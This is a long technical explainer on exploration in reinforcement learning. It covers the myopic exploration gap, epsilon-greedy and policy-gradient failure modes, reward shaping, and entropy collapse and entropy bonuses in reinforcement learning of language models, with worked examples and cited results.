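Here, a suitable policy can get from any state to any other within r steps with probability at least δ, and μ is the share of its time that this policy spends in its least-visited state. With four actions and ε = 0.1, each extra step in r multiplies the bound on the learning time by 40. Learning can be faster than this upper bound, but it does take that long on problems like the combination lock.

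A large ε helps the agent learn the ratings faster, but the agent keeps making random moves after the ratings are right. The bound on the squared error for the policy the agent actually follows includes a term of 12ε²/(1 − γ)⁴ for these moves. At ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95 this term is about 19,000, although the squared error cannot exceed 1,600, so the formula is useful for the direction of the trade-off but not its size.

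### The myopic exploration gap

How long an agent stays on a shortcut depends on how much better some alternative is and on how often noise reveals it. Dann and colleagues combine the two in the myopic exploration gap. Let f be the agent's current ratings, π_f the greedy policy under those ratings, and expl(f) the noisy policy that the agent runs. For a problem with finitely many states and actions, the definition is

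gap(f) = max over π′ and c ≥ 1 of [ V(π′) − V(π_f) ] / √c

where, for every state s, action a and step h,

d(s, a) under π′ ≤ c × d(s, a) under expl(f)

d(s, a) under π_f ≤ c × d(s, a) under expl(f)

V is a policy's expected return from the start of an episode, scaled so that no episode's return exceeds 1, and d is the state-visitation distribution. The difference V(π′) − V(π_f) is the expected return the agent would gain by switching from π_f to the alternative policy π′.

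The *exploration radius* c measures how rarely the noisy agent sees what the alternative policy π′ would see. If π′ always ends in a state that the noisy agent reaches in one episode out of 10,000, c is at least 10,000. The other constraint applies the same test to the greedy policy, because the agent must also estimate the value of its current behaviour. This constraint is usually easy to meet. Over 13 steps with four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent makes every greedy choice in 36% of episodes, so a c of 2.8 is enough.

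The square root arises because detecting a difference of Δ between two noisy averages takes about 1/Δ² samples. If only one episode in c supplies a useful sample, the agent needs about c/Δ² episodes, which is 1/gap².

Because the definition takes the maximum over all alternatives, the agent doesn't have to find the best policy all at once. A slightly better policy two moves away can give a larger gap than the optimal policy ten moves away. The agent learns quickly when it can make a series of small, nearby improvements, and gets stuck when every better policy is far from its current one.

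Dann and colleagues prove that the number of episodes in which the agent acts on ratings from any given set of bad tables is at most of the order of

H² D / gap²

multiplied by some logarithms. H is the number of steps in an episode, gap is the smallest gap in the set, and D measures how complex the ratings can be. For a table, D is at most the number of states times the number of actions. The proof covers an agent that refits its whole table to all past data before each episode. Ordinary Q-learning, which corrects one entry at a time, may need longer.

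They also construct problems that take at least on the order of S/gap² episodes, where S is the number of states, so a better analysis could not remove the 1/gap². In the simplest version, the agent can follow a chain by choosing one particular action at every step, or leave it. Leaving immediately gives a guaranteed total reward of 1/8, received in small amounts. Staying to the end gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/8 and nothing otherwise.

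The agent begins with one sample of every action. With probability 5/8, its sample of the final reward is zero, so it rates the end of the chain as worthless and leaves at the first step, taking a shortcut worth a third as much as the best policy. To correct this, it needs another sample of the final reward, which requires choosing an action it rates lower at every step of the chain. It therefore stays on the shortcut for about (A/ε)^h episodes, where h is the number of steps in the chain.

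### The worst case

No problem can be harder than a certain limit. Take any episode and divide its probability under π′ by its probability under the noisy agent. The environment's own randomness cancels out. At each step there remains the probability that π′ takes the action, which is at most 1, divided by the probability that the noisy agent takes it, which is at least ε/A. Over H steps the ratio is at most (A/ε)^H. A lemma by Dann and colleagues shows that c never has to exceed this ratio, so

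c ≤ (A/ε)^H and gap(f) ≥ (ε/A)^(H/2) × [ V* − V(π_f) ]

where V* is the best possible return. The corollary in the published paper prints the bound on c upside down, as (ε/A)^H. That number is below 1, and c is at least 1 by definition. The proof in the appendix has it the right way up.

The same argument works for softmax with e^(−β) in place of ε, if all ratings lie between 0 and 1. A softmax agent with β = 2.3 therefore has the same worst case as an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1.

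### Three grids with the same best route

Dann and colleagues apply the gap to three versions of one grid. All three have the same start, goal and moves, and an episode lasts 13 steps, just enough to reach the goal without a detour. On the goal-only grid, the agent gets a reward only at the goal. On the helpful grid, breadcrumbs mark the shortest route, and the agent earns 1/(2H) the first time it reaches each one. On the misleading grid, the breadcrumbs lead away from the goal into a corner. On all three grids, the best policy is to walk to the goal.

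With four actions, and breadcrumbs every three steps, the formulas give these values:

| Grid and stage of learning | Gap | 1/gap² at ε = 0.1 | 1/gap² at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only, worst ratings | ½ (ε/4)^(13/2) | 3 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Helpful breadcrumbs | at least (1/26) (ε/4)^(3/2) | at most 4 × 10⁷ | at most 2 × 10⁶ |
| Misleading breadcrumbs, trail not yet complete | at least (1/26) (ε/4)^(3/2) | at most 4 × 10⁷ | at most 2 × 10⁶ |
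| Misleading breadcrumbs, agent follows the whole trail | ½ (ε/4)^(13/2) | 3 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

On the helpful grid, any suboptimal policy misses a breadcrumb or the goal, which it can reach by changing at most three actions. The same is true on the misleading grid until the agent has collected the last breadcrumb. After that, the only better policy goes to the goal, which is 13 moves away in another direction. The returns would improve steadily and then plateau, which looks a lot like success, but the plateau is at about 0.15 if the trail has four breadcrumbs, while the goal gives a reward of 1.

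The misleading trail is an exploration failure by the definition used so far, because the goal is still the best destination under the written reward. Tripling ε shortens the wait on the completed trail by a factor of about 1.6 million, but the wait is still too long to be practical.

The figures for the goal-only grid and the completed trail are equal, but the two differ in practice. The gap on the goal-only grid is so small because it describes an agent whose ratings are wrong at every step, though nothing on that grid makes them wrong. As on the plain combination lock, an agent that starts with a table of zeros and breaks ties at random plays uniformly, so it takes the right 13 actions about once in 4¹³, or 67 million, episodes. Dann and colleagues also estimate that the goal-only grid takes on the order of A^H episodes. The misleading trail does make the ratings wrong, because the agent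 has learned that following the trail leads to more reward.

The upper bound is also far too pessimistic as an estimate of training time. On a grid of 50 cells, H²D/gap² for the helpful breadcrumbs is more than a trillion episodes. A direct count gives fewer than 400,000, even if the agent has to act against its ratings at each of the three moves to every breadcrumb. The bound is so much higher because it also covers noisy rewards and environments much less orderly than a grid, while here a single visit to a breadcrumb shows its value. The gap ranks the three situations sensibly, but it isn't a good guide to how many episodes training will take.

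For a deterministic problem, the direct count is easy to make. Take a route that earns more than the agent's present behaviour, for instance from a demonstration, and count the moves at which it departs from the agent's best-rated action. If a route of n moves has k such departures, the agent follows it in one episode with probability

(ε/A)^k × (1 − ε + ε/A)^(n − k)

On a 13-move route with four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent completes a route that requires one departure from its greedy policy about once in 100 episodes. It completes one that requires three departures about once in 140,000 episodes, and one that requires five about once in 190 million. In a million episodes, it would almost certainly find an improvement that requires three departures and would probably miss one that requires four. Other good routes raise these odds, so these figures are rough upper limits on how many episodes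 the agent needs to find an improvement.

### Shaping the reward leaves the gap unchanged

Breadcrumbs are one way to help an agent along, and they can mislead it or even change which policy is best. *Potential-based reward shaping* is a popular alternative that avoids the second danger. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for every rise in potential and charges it for every fall:

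r′ = r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the potential terms that shaping adds and subtracts cancel, except those for the first and last states. If Φ is zero in both states, every policy gets the same total reward as it would without shaping.

Dann and colleagues point out that, for a table of ratings, the gap is the same with shaping as without it. Rewards affect the gap only through the returns of whole policies, and shaping changes neither those returns nor how often a given policy visits a state. Breadcrumbs do change the gap, because the agent keeps what it earns from them and a policy that collects three is worth more than one that collects two.

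An example in the paper's appendix reconciles this result with many practitioners' finding that shaping speeds up learning. The agent walks down a binary tree, choosing left or right at each level, and the original reward is 1 at a single leaf. The shaped reward is +1 for the first correct turn and −1 for the first wrong turn after that.

If the value table starts at zero, an agent trained on the shaped reward soon finds the first correct turn and values it at +1. Each later wrong turn gives a reward of −1, which lowers its value below that of the untried turn, so the agent takes the other turn next time. It learns the whole route in about H/ε episodes. If the table starts at −1 instead, a wrong turn leaves its value unchanged. The two turns stay tied, and the agent needs about 2^(H−2) episodes to complete the route by chance. With the same shaped reward, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, learning takes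 roughly 260,000 episodes when the table starts at −1 and 200 when it starts at zero.

The shaped reward and the starting table together made untried actions look better than they were, so the agent tried them. Leaving the original reward alone and starting the table at 1 for all actions in the states on the correct path below the root would have the same effect. Both methods require the designer to know something about the path beforehand. A designer who adds potential-based shaping and sees no improvement should therefore check the table's starting values before raising ε.

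### What this implies for choosing ε

Regret is the return that an agent gives up over T episodes, compared with always following the best policy. Epsilon-greedy loses return in two ways. Random moves cost at most εH per episode, however good the ratings are. In other episodes the greedy policy itself is still suboptimal, and the bound based on the gap limits how many of those there are. On the helpful grid, with breadcrumbs every B steps, Dann and colleagues get a regret of the order of

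ε H T + S A^(1+B) H⁴ / ε^B

With B = 3, doubling ε doubles the loss from random moves and cuts the bound on the remaining loss to an eighth.

More generally, suppose the gap is always at least on the order of (ε/A)^(h/2) times the current policy's shortfall. Roughly, something better is never more than h exploratory actions away. The best constant ε then depends on h and the planned length of the run.

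| Exploratory actions needed, h | Best ε falls as | Cut in ε for a run 1,000 times as long | Regret grows as | Extra length needed to halve the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/3) | 10-fold | T^(2/3) | 8-fold |
| 3 | T^(−1/5) | 4-fold | T^(4/5) | 32-fold |
| 13 | T^(−1/15) | 1.6-fold | T^(14/15) | 33,000-fold |

The row for h = 1 includes the contextual bandit and matches the known rate for epsilon-greedy in that setting. When a better behaviour is further away, ε should be higher and should fall more slowly as the run gets longer. But h is rarely known in advance and can change during training. On the misleading grid, h is 3 while the agent follows the trail and rises to 13 at the end of the trail, so an ε that suits the first half of the run is much too low for the second.

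These results hold only for a constant ε. For a decaying ε, *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gives what it describes as the first regret bound for Q-learning with the usual update and no bonus for uncertainty. The agent mixes uniform random actions with a softmax that becomes almost greedy. When ε falls at about n^(−1/10), where n is the step number, regret over N steps grows at most slightly faster than N^(9/10). On that schedule, ε is still about 0.25 after a million steps and takes ten billion to reach 0.1.

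Singh and colleagues found a weaker guarantee for pure softmax exploration that depends on how much better the best action is than the next best. The temperature has to fall slowly to keep the agent exploring, so the agent keeps choosing slightly inferior actions. Optimising their formula gives an exponent of about 0.94 at best. If the two actions differ by 5% of the largest possible return, the exponent is 0.997, which is hardly better than never learning. Algorithms that favour uncertain actions achieve √N. It is not known whether epsilon-greedy Q-learning can do better than N^(9/10), so the slow schedule may be due more to the proof than to the algorithm.

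### Why epsilon-greedy often works anyway

Foster and Rakhlin write that it is still unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, and in which domains. Worst-case estimates like 10²¹ are little help in answering this, because standard algorithms with random exploration solve many tasks that should be infeasible by those estimates.

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) studied 155 deterministic problems: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen video-game benchmark and 33 on MiniGrid gridworlds. They listed every state and transition of each problem, up to tens of millions of states, to compute the optimal policy and several theoretical bounds exactly. They then ran PPO and DQN on each problem for five million steps. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 problems, and DQN, which uses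 epsilon-greedy, found one in 117.

In 104 of the 155 problems, an agent could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest expected return if all later actions were random. PPO solved 77% of the problems with this property and 29% of those without it. Where the property holds, the agent can identify the best action from the results of random play, so it doesn't need a long sequence of lucky moves before it learns anything. The misleading grid almost certainly lacks this property, because random play from near the start is far more likely to find a breadcrumb than the goal.

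The property isn't enough by itself, since the difference may be too small to measure. On a lock with one reward at the end, the correct first action is better even under random play, but only by a minute amount. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define the *effective horizon* through a simple algorithm. At each step the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random play, repeats this m times, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average. The effective horizon is

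H_eff = k + log_A(m)

for the choice of k and m that makes this as small as possible while giving at least an even chance of finding the optimal policy. The algorithm then needs H² A^(H_eff) time steps, where H is again the length of the episode.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, with three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. With that value, the formula gives about 180 million training steps, compared with a worst case of about 10²⁵ for a problem of that length. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million.

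On this account, late rewards don't necessarily make a problem hard to learn. If every correct action adds 1 to a total that the agent receives only at the end, the effective horizon stays short, because each correct action raises the average result of random play. The agent also doesn't need to visit every state, so a branching problem can be easy to learn even if its covering length is enormous.

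Laidlaw and colleagues compared how well different bounds predicted the number of steps the algorithms needed on the problems they solved. One alternative bound, the *effective planning window*, counts how many steps ahead an agent must look if it ignores all later rewards. The table gives the rank correlation between each bound and the actual number of steps, and the factor by which the bound was typically off.

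| Bound based on | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering length | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 3.9 million |
| Directed exploration | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |

The effective horizon ranked the problems best by a clear margin. It was less impressive at predicting whether DQN would succeed at all, with 86% accuracy compared with 85% for the covering length and 75% for always predicting success.

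The results on potential-based shaping are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Across 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid problems, the effective horizon's predictions of how much shaping would help had a correlation with the actual change of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning window's predictions were better for DQN, with a correlation of 0.70. Predicting no change for DQN was typically off by a factor of 1.9, while the effective horizon's predictions were typically off by a factor of 12. Shaping usually made less than a twofold difference to either algorithm, which fits the result that it does not change the myopic exploration gap.

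Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison doesn't include the myopic exploration gap, so it doesn't test whether the gap would rank real problems correctly. They call the bounds based on the gap "impractical and often vacuous", and the trillion episodes for a small grid with breadcrumbs support that criticism as far as the size of the bounds is concerned. The effective horizon is a property of the whole problem and assumes random play from the beginning, while the gap depends on the agent's current value estimates, so only the gap can show that an agent has just reached a dead end.

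The two-thirds figure probably overstates how often random play identifies the best action in general, because researchers tend to keep benchmarks on which standard algorithms make some progress, and Laidlaw and colleagues cut episodes to between 10 and 200 steps to keep the tables manageable. They also recorded only whether an algorithm reached the optimum, so some of the failures they counted may be optimisation failures of the kind Berseth measured. The restriction to deterministic problems is a less serious limitation. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the definition of the effective horizon to problems with random transitions, and there too PPO was most likely to find an optimal policy where a few steps of lookahead followed by random play were enough to identify the best action.

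## Why can policy-gradient learners commit to a worse behaviour?

Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε keeps trying every action, however wrong its value estimates are. A policy-gradient learner has no such safeguard because it explores only by sampling from the policy it is training. Each update therefore also changes the data it collects next. If an update makes the better action less likely, the agent has fewer chances to learn that it is better.

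### Two arms and an unlucky start

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, study this effect in a problem with one state and two actions, usually called arms. The better arm always pays 1 and the worse arm always pays 0. The agent pulls the better arm with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the only number it adjusts. After each pull, plain policy gradient makes one of these changes:

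better arm: θ ← θ + α (1 − b)(1 − p)

worse arm: θ ← θ + α b p

Here α is the step size and b is the *baseline*, a number that the algorithm subtracts from every reward. With b = −1, the update uses 2 and 1 instead of the actual rewards, 1 and 0. Both values are positive, so pulling either arm makes the agent more likely to pull it again.

*Natural policy gradient* divides each change in θ by p(1 − p). When the agent is nearly certain of its choice, a change in θ hardly affects the policy, so the division makes the step larger to compensate.

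Suppose α is 0.5, the agent starts at p = 0.5, and it pulls the worse arm first. Under natural policy gradient, θ falls by 1 and p drops to 0.27. A second pull of the worse arm takes p to 0.16. Under plain policy gradient, the same two pulls take p only to 0.44 and then 0.38. The table continues this run of worse-arm pulls.

| Worse arm pulled from the start, times in a row | Plain: chance of such a run | Plain: chance that the next pull is the better arm | Natural: chance of such a run | Natural: chance that the next pull is the better arm |
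|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 44% | 50% | 27% |
| 2 | 28% | 38% | 37% | 16% |
| 5 | 8% | 27% | 26% | 3% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 17% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 10% | 24.2% | 0.002% |

Under natural policy gradient, about 24% of agents never pull the better arm. Under plain policy gradient, an agent eventually tries it, because the probability p of choosing the better arm is still about 2/n after n pulls of the worse one, which shrinks slowly enough.

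Chung and colleagues ran natural policy gradient 100 times at each of three step sizes, for 200 steps per run, with b = −1. The agent settled on the worse arm in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest. The reward is correct and has no noise, so a learner that remembered each arm's reward would need to pull each arm only once to identify the better one.

### How fast an algorithm commits

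Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure this tendency with the *committal rate*. Imagine that the agent happens to take the same action a at every step, and let π_t(a) be the probability of that action after t steps. The committal rate is

κ(a) = the largest k for which t^k × [1 − π_t(a)] stays bounded as t grows

(strictly, the supremum of such k). If the probability left for all other actions shrinks like 1/t, κ is 1. If it shrinks exponentially, κ is infinite. If it never drops below some fixed positive level, κ is 0.

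Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm can be guaranteed to reach the optimum only if κ is at most 1 for every suboptimal action. The chance of repeating action a forever is the product of π_t(a) over all steps t. This product is above zero if the probabilities of choosing another action, 1 − π_t(a), have a finite sum, as they do when they shrink exponentially. At κ = 1 they shrink like 1/t, which has an infinite sum, so the agent is certain to try another action eventually.

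Plain policy gradient with a softmax policy has κ = 1, and natural policy gradient has an infinite κ. Natural policy gradient has a positive probability of committing permanently to any given action, however bad. For plain policy gradient, Mei and colleagues prove that the probability of still being noticeably below the optimum at step t goes to zero as t grows. They also state the stronger result that a run reaches the optimum with probability 1.

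A low committal rate isn't enough by itself, since an agent that never updates has κ = 0 and learns nothing.

The ranking of the two methods reverses if the agent can compute exact gradients instead of estimating them from samples. Both then reach the optimum, but the shortfall shrinks exponentially with natural policy gradient and only at a rate of 1/t with the plain method. Mei and colleagues show that no algorithm can both converge faster than 1/t and be guaranteed to find the optimum if it commits equally fast to the best action and to some worse one. Their proof assumes that choosing the best action never reduces its probability.

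One remedy is to train several agents and keep the best. If 22% of runs fail, three independent runs all fail about 1% of the time. Mei and colleagues use this chance of failure to explain why PPO's results vary so much between random seeds, since PPO derives from natural policy gradient. The explanation is plausible, but their theory assumes noise-free positive rewards, and they leave open how PPO's limits on update size affect the chance of failure.

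### The baseline can decide the outcome

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, so researchers usually choose it to reduce noise. Chung and colleagues show that it also affects how readily the agent commits to a behaviour. In the two-armed problem, if the baseline b is between 0 and 1, the worse arm gives a reward below the baseline, so pulling it makes the agent less likely to pull it again. Every pull of either arm then moves the agent towards the better one.

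Their next example has three arms that give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent starts out choosing them with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. They compared the baseline that minimises noise with two others, 0.5 higher and 0.5 lower, which are as noisy as each other. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best arm. With the lower one, some runs settled on the second-best arm. Some runs with the minimum-noise baseline did too, because that baseline can fall below 0.7, and then each pull of the second-best arm makes the agent more likely to choose that arm again.

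Using the policy's current average reward as the baseline also led all 15 runs to the best arm, though sometimes slowly. GRPO's group average is a similar baseline, so GRPO should be less prone to reinforcing a bad answer merely because the model sampled it. GRPO can still reinforce a mediocre answer when most others are worse. At the start of the three-armed example, the average reward is only 0.09, so the 0.7 arm is far above average. If the policy later produces only that answer, GRPO has no signal to change it.

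Chung and colleagues also prove that sampling every action with sufficient probability at each step restores convergence. A constant ε ensures this sampling.

### A chain where "always go left" is a local optimum

In problems with many steps, an agent can get stuck even with exact gradients and no bad luck. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with a chain of states. With five states, and their costs written as negative rewards, it looks like this:

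```
state      1     2     3     4     5
reward    -1    -2    -2    -2     0
         start
```

The agent moves left or right, and a move off either end leaves it in place. With γ = 0.95, always going left is worth −20 and always going right is worth −6.4. Choosing at random is worth −28.5, so always going left improves on it.

If the policy goes right in state s with probability π(s), the effect on return of increasing π(s) slightly is proportional to

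d(s) × [ Q(s, right) − Q(s, left) ]

where d(s) is the share of time that the agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. An agent that always goes left never leaves state 1, so d(s) is zero everywhere else and the gradient there is zero too. In state 1, one move right followed by a return to the left is worth −20.95, which is worse than staying at −20. No small change to the policy improves the return, so "always go left" is a local optimum.

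An agent that starts out random can also commit to the worse behaviour. In this five-state version, the gradient pushes it left in states 1 and 2 and right in the other three, so the outcome depends on how quickly each part of the policy changes. On a longer chain, an agent that is more likely to move left than right needs exponentially many steps to reach the right end.

Starting some episodes in every state removes the trap. An agent that always goes left but sometimes starts in state 4 finds that moving right is slightly better, because state 5 has no penalty. It learns to stay in state 5, which makes going right much better from state 4, then from state 3, and so on back to the start. Bhandari and Russo prove that, for finite problems where the policy can choose separately in each state, no suboptimal policy is a stopping point for exact gradients, provided the starting states cover every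 state the optimal policy visits.

The same parameters of a neural network affect its actions in many states, so training doesn't adjust each state's action separately. Bhandari and Russo illustrate the difficulty with two states, left and right, and a policy that must go right with the same probability q in both. The penalty is 1 for staying left, 0 for staying right and 2 for switching. After the first move, the average penalty per step is 1 + 2q − 3q², which rises until q = 1/3 and then falls to zero at q = 1. A learner that starts well below 1/3 moves to q = 0, even if half its episodes start on the right.

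### Slow learning can look like a wrong choice

Plain policy gradient reaches the best arm eventually, but it may take far too long. With exact gradients and a suitable step size, Mei and colleagues bound the shortfall after t steps by

5 / (c² t)

where c is the lowest probability that the policy ever gives the best action. If c is 0.5, 200 steps guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. If c is 0.01, the same guarantee takes 500,000 steps. In problems with many states, c can be exponentially small in the number of states.

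Three kinds of agent can have the same flat reward curve over a short run: a slow learner, one that has committed to a worse behaviour after bad luck, and one at the left end of the chain. Longer training helps the slow learner, a new random seed may help the agent that had bad luck, and the agent on the chain needs other starting states. If a demonstration of better behaviour exists, the probability that the policy gives to each demonstrated action helps to tell these cases apart. An exponential fall suggests that the agent is committing, while a low but stable probability suggests slow learning.

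### What an entropy bonus can repair

*Entropy* measures how spread out a policy's choices are:

H(s) = − Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

A policy's entropy is 0.69 for an even choice between two actions, 0.056 for a 99-to-1 split and zero when the policy is certain. An *entropy bonus* adds β times the average entropy to the return the agent maximises, so the agent loses this bonus as its policy becomes certain.

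In the two-armed problem, the bonus prevents permanent commitment. Under natural policy gradient with b = −1, each pull of the worse arm lowers θ by about α, while the bonus raises it by αβ|θ|. The two balance at θ = −1/β, where the agent still pulls the better arm with probability about e^(−1/β), or once in 150 pulls at β = 0.2 and once in 22,000 at β = 0.1.

The bonus also changes which policy is best. For a problem with one state, the new optimum is

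π(a) ∝ exp(r(a)/β)

At β = 0.2, the agent chooses an arm about 150 times as often as another whose reward is lower by 1. If the rewards differ by only 0.1, it ends up choosing the worse arm 38% of the time. Lowering β during training removes this distortion, but also removes the protection against committing to a worse arm.

An entropy bonus still explores at random. At most it can return the policy to choosing actions uniformly at random, which hardly ever opens a long combination lock. On the five-state chain, the bonus keeps the agent moving right some of the time, but the agent needs four right moves in a row to reach the end directly. If the shortcut is optimal because the reward is wrong, the bonus doesn't correct the reward.

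### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, so its actions are the 150,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer, and the model receives a reward if the answer is correct. *Entropy collapse* is a sharp drop in the model's average entropy per token early in training, after which the model keeps producing much the same answers.

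Policies often have little entropy to lose when training starts. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an average entropy of 0.3657 for its model before training, which is about the uncertainty of an even choice among 1.4 tokens.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy collapsed across many runs without any entropy control, and that performance then levelled off. They fitted the relation

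R = −a e^H + b

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. At zero entropy performance reaches a ceiling of b − a. For a model that starts at 0.3657, the fit would allow a total gain of 0.44a. But this is a curve fitted to runs where entropy fell as performance rose, so it can't establish that keeping entropy higher would raise the ceiling.

They attribute the fall in entropy to updates that tend to favour tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. When a likely token appears in a successful answer, the update makes it even more likely and entropy drops. Entropy rises when the successful answer contains an unlikely token, but this happens less often.

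Cui and colleagues therefore restrict updates on the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. Their Clip-Cov method ignores the updates for a small share of these tokens, while KL-Cov penalises large changes to their probabilities. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applied the KL-Cov penalty to only 0.02% of tokens. *Recipe*, the method's page in the documentation for the training library verl, lists average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

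Besides the reward, clipping can contribute to collapse. PPO and GRPO *clip* updates by no longer changing a token's probability once it has moved beyond a set range. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that entropy falls when clipping limits probability increases for tokens in good answers, and rises when it limits decreases for tokens in bad answers. A developer can therefore control entropy to some extent by adjusting the two limits, without adding a bonus.

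### Why bonuses are fragile over large vocabularies and long answers

In a two-armed bandit, an entropy bonus moves probability to the only other arm. In a language model, nearly all the possible next tokens are nonsense at any given point. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, report that fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens in one model's vocabulary typically have a probability above one in a million. An entropy bonus on the full distribution rewards the model for spreading probability over all the rest.

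Long answers make this worse because the model continues from whatever it has already written. Suppose a bonus causes one nonsensical token in every 10,000. The chance that an answer contains at least one is then about 0.3% for 32 tokens, 5% for 512 tokens and 56% for 8,192 tokens. A model can sometimes recover from a stray token, so not all of these answers fail.

*TRE* (2026) reports results that fit this account. Small bonuses, with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001, consistently helped when answers were limited to 512 tokens on maths problems or 32 tokens on an arithmetic game. With longer limits, models trained with the bonus failed to use the extra tokens.

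Hu and colleagues tested the role of unlikely tokens directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with answers of up to 8,192 tokens and evaluated it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Accuracy was 57.92% without a bonus, 53.23% with a bonus over the whole vocabulary, and 58.13% with the same bonus over only the likely tokens. Leaving out the unlikely tokens prevented the drop in accuracy, but the improvement over using no bonus was negligible.

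This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, but it is weak. Hu and colleagues did not repeat training with different seeds, and the drop of 4.7 points equals about one and a half problems. They describe the scores as averages over eight attempts per problem, which can only change in steps of 0.42 points. Neither of the two scores with a bonus is a multiple of that step, so they may have been evaluated differently from the score without a bonus.

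### Do entropy bonuses help at all?

In *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, Gu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and tested it on five sets of maths problems. They found a small benefit on average.

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.20 | 88.20 |
| AIME 2024 | 31.00 | 38.33 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 28.33 |
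| AMC 2023 | 78.25 | 75.50 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.74 | 57.24 |
| Average | 56.50 | 57.52 |

The whole gain comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Without that benchmark, the average is 62.9 for plain GRPO and 62.3 with the bonus. Relaxing the upper clipping limit did better than the bonus, with an average of 58.75 when AIME 2024 is included. Gu and colleagues also give inconsistent values for the bonus coefficient, although the method depends heavily on it.

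Their other experiments are more informative about the effect of entropy. The baseline, which scores every correct answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, averaged 53.71. Giving correct answers more weight on prompts where the model rarely succeeded raised entropy and increased the average to 55.31. Giving wrong answers more weight on prompts the model usually solved, and less on hard ones, lowered entropy, but the average still increased to 54.49.

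Adding a uniform bonus to the simple method also raised entropy, but the share of prompts on which every attempt failed hardly changed. The model varied its answers more without solving problems it had previously failed.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes strong published results both with and without entropy bonuses and concludes that the value of these bonuses depends on the setting. Overall, the evidence supports small bonuses for short answers. For long answers, nobody has shown a reliable benefit from applying an entropy bonus over the whole vocabulary, and a badly chosen coefficient can do serious harm.

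Other methods try to add randomness where it is more useful. *Let It Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) samples the early tokens of an answer at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, then gradually lowers the temperature. The early tokens largely determine the model's approach, so varying them produces different solutions, while the later steps stay coherent. The paper reports better exploration than with a fixed temperature, and entropy no longer fell steadily from the start of training. Hu and colleagues instead add a random number to half of the prompts and train the model to answer confidently but differently for each number. This method scored 62.08% on AIME 2024, but on a weaker model it was about equal to GRPO across five tests (41.42% against 41.22%).

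Low entropy doesn't prove that a run has failed. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early in training and still finished with 71.0% on MATH-500 at 7 billion parameters, although the best method reached 77.2%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, describes runs where low entropy meant the model was getting better at the task, and a run where entropy stayed high while accuracy rose and fell.

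Controlling entropy doesn't guarantee a stable run either. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH-500 between steps 3,600 and 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, so almost none contained a final result and nearly all failed. Most groups of attempts then had no differences in reward to learn from, which left Clip-Cov with almost nothing to act on. Tracking how many groups contain both successes and failures would show this loss of signal directly.

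## What do directed exploration methods change?

Epsilon-greedy, policy sampling and entropy bonuses all vary an agent's choices without recording which ones it has already tried. Directed exploration keeps an exact or approximate record and sends the agent towards whatever it knows least about. In problems with few states, this can replace an exponentially long search with a short one. In large problems, a neural network has to estimate what is new, and the agent can collect reward from errors in that estimate.

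### Optimism and posterior sampling

*Optimism* means rating each action as highly as the data allow. For a single choice repeated over many rounds, the standard method is the *upper confidence bound* (UCB). With rewards between 0 and 1, Foster and Rakhlin give the rating of action a as

rating(a) = average reward from a + √( 2 log(2T²A/δ) / n(a) )

Here n(a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a, T is the number of rounds, A is the number of actions, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The agent always takes the action with the highest rating and never acts at random.

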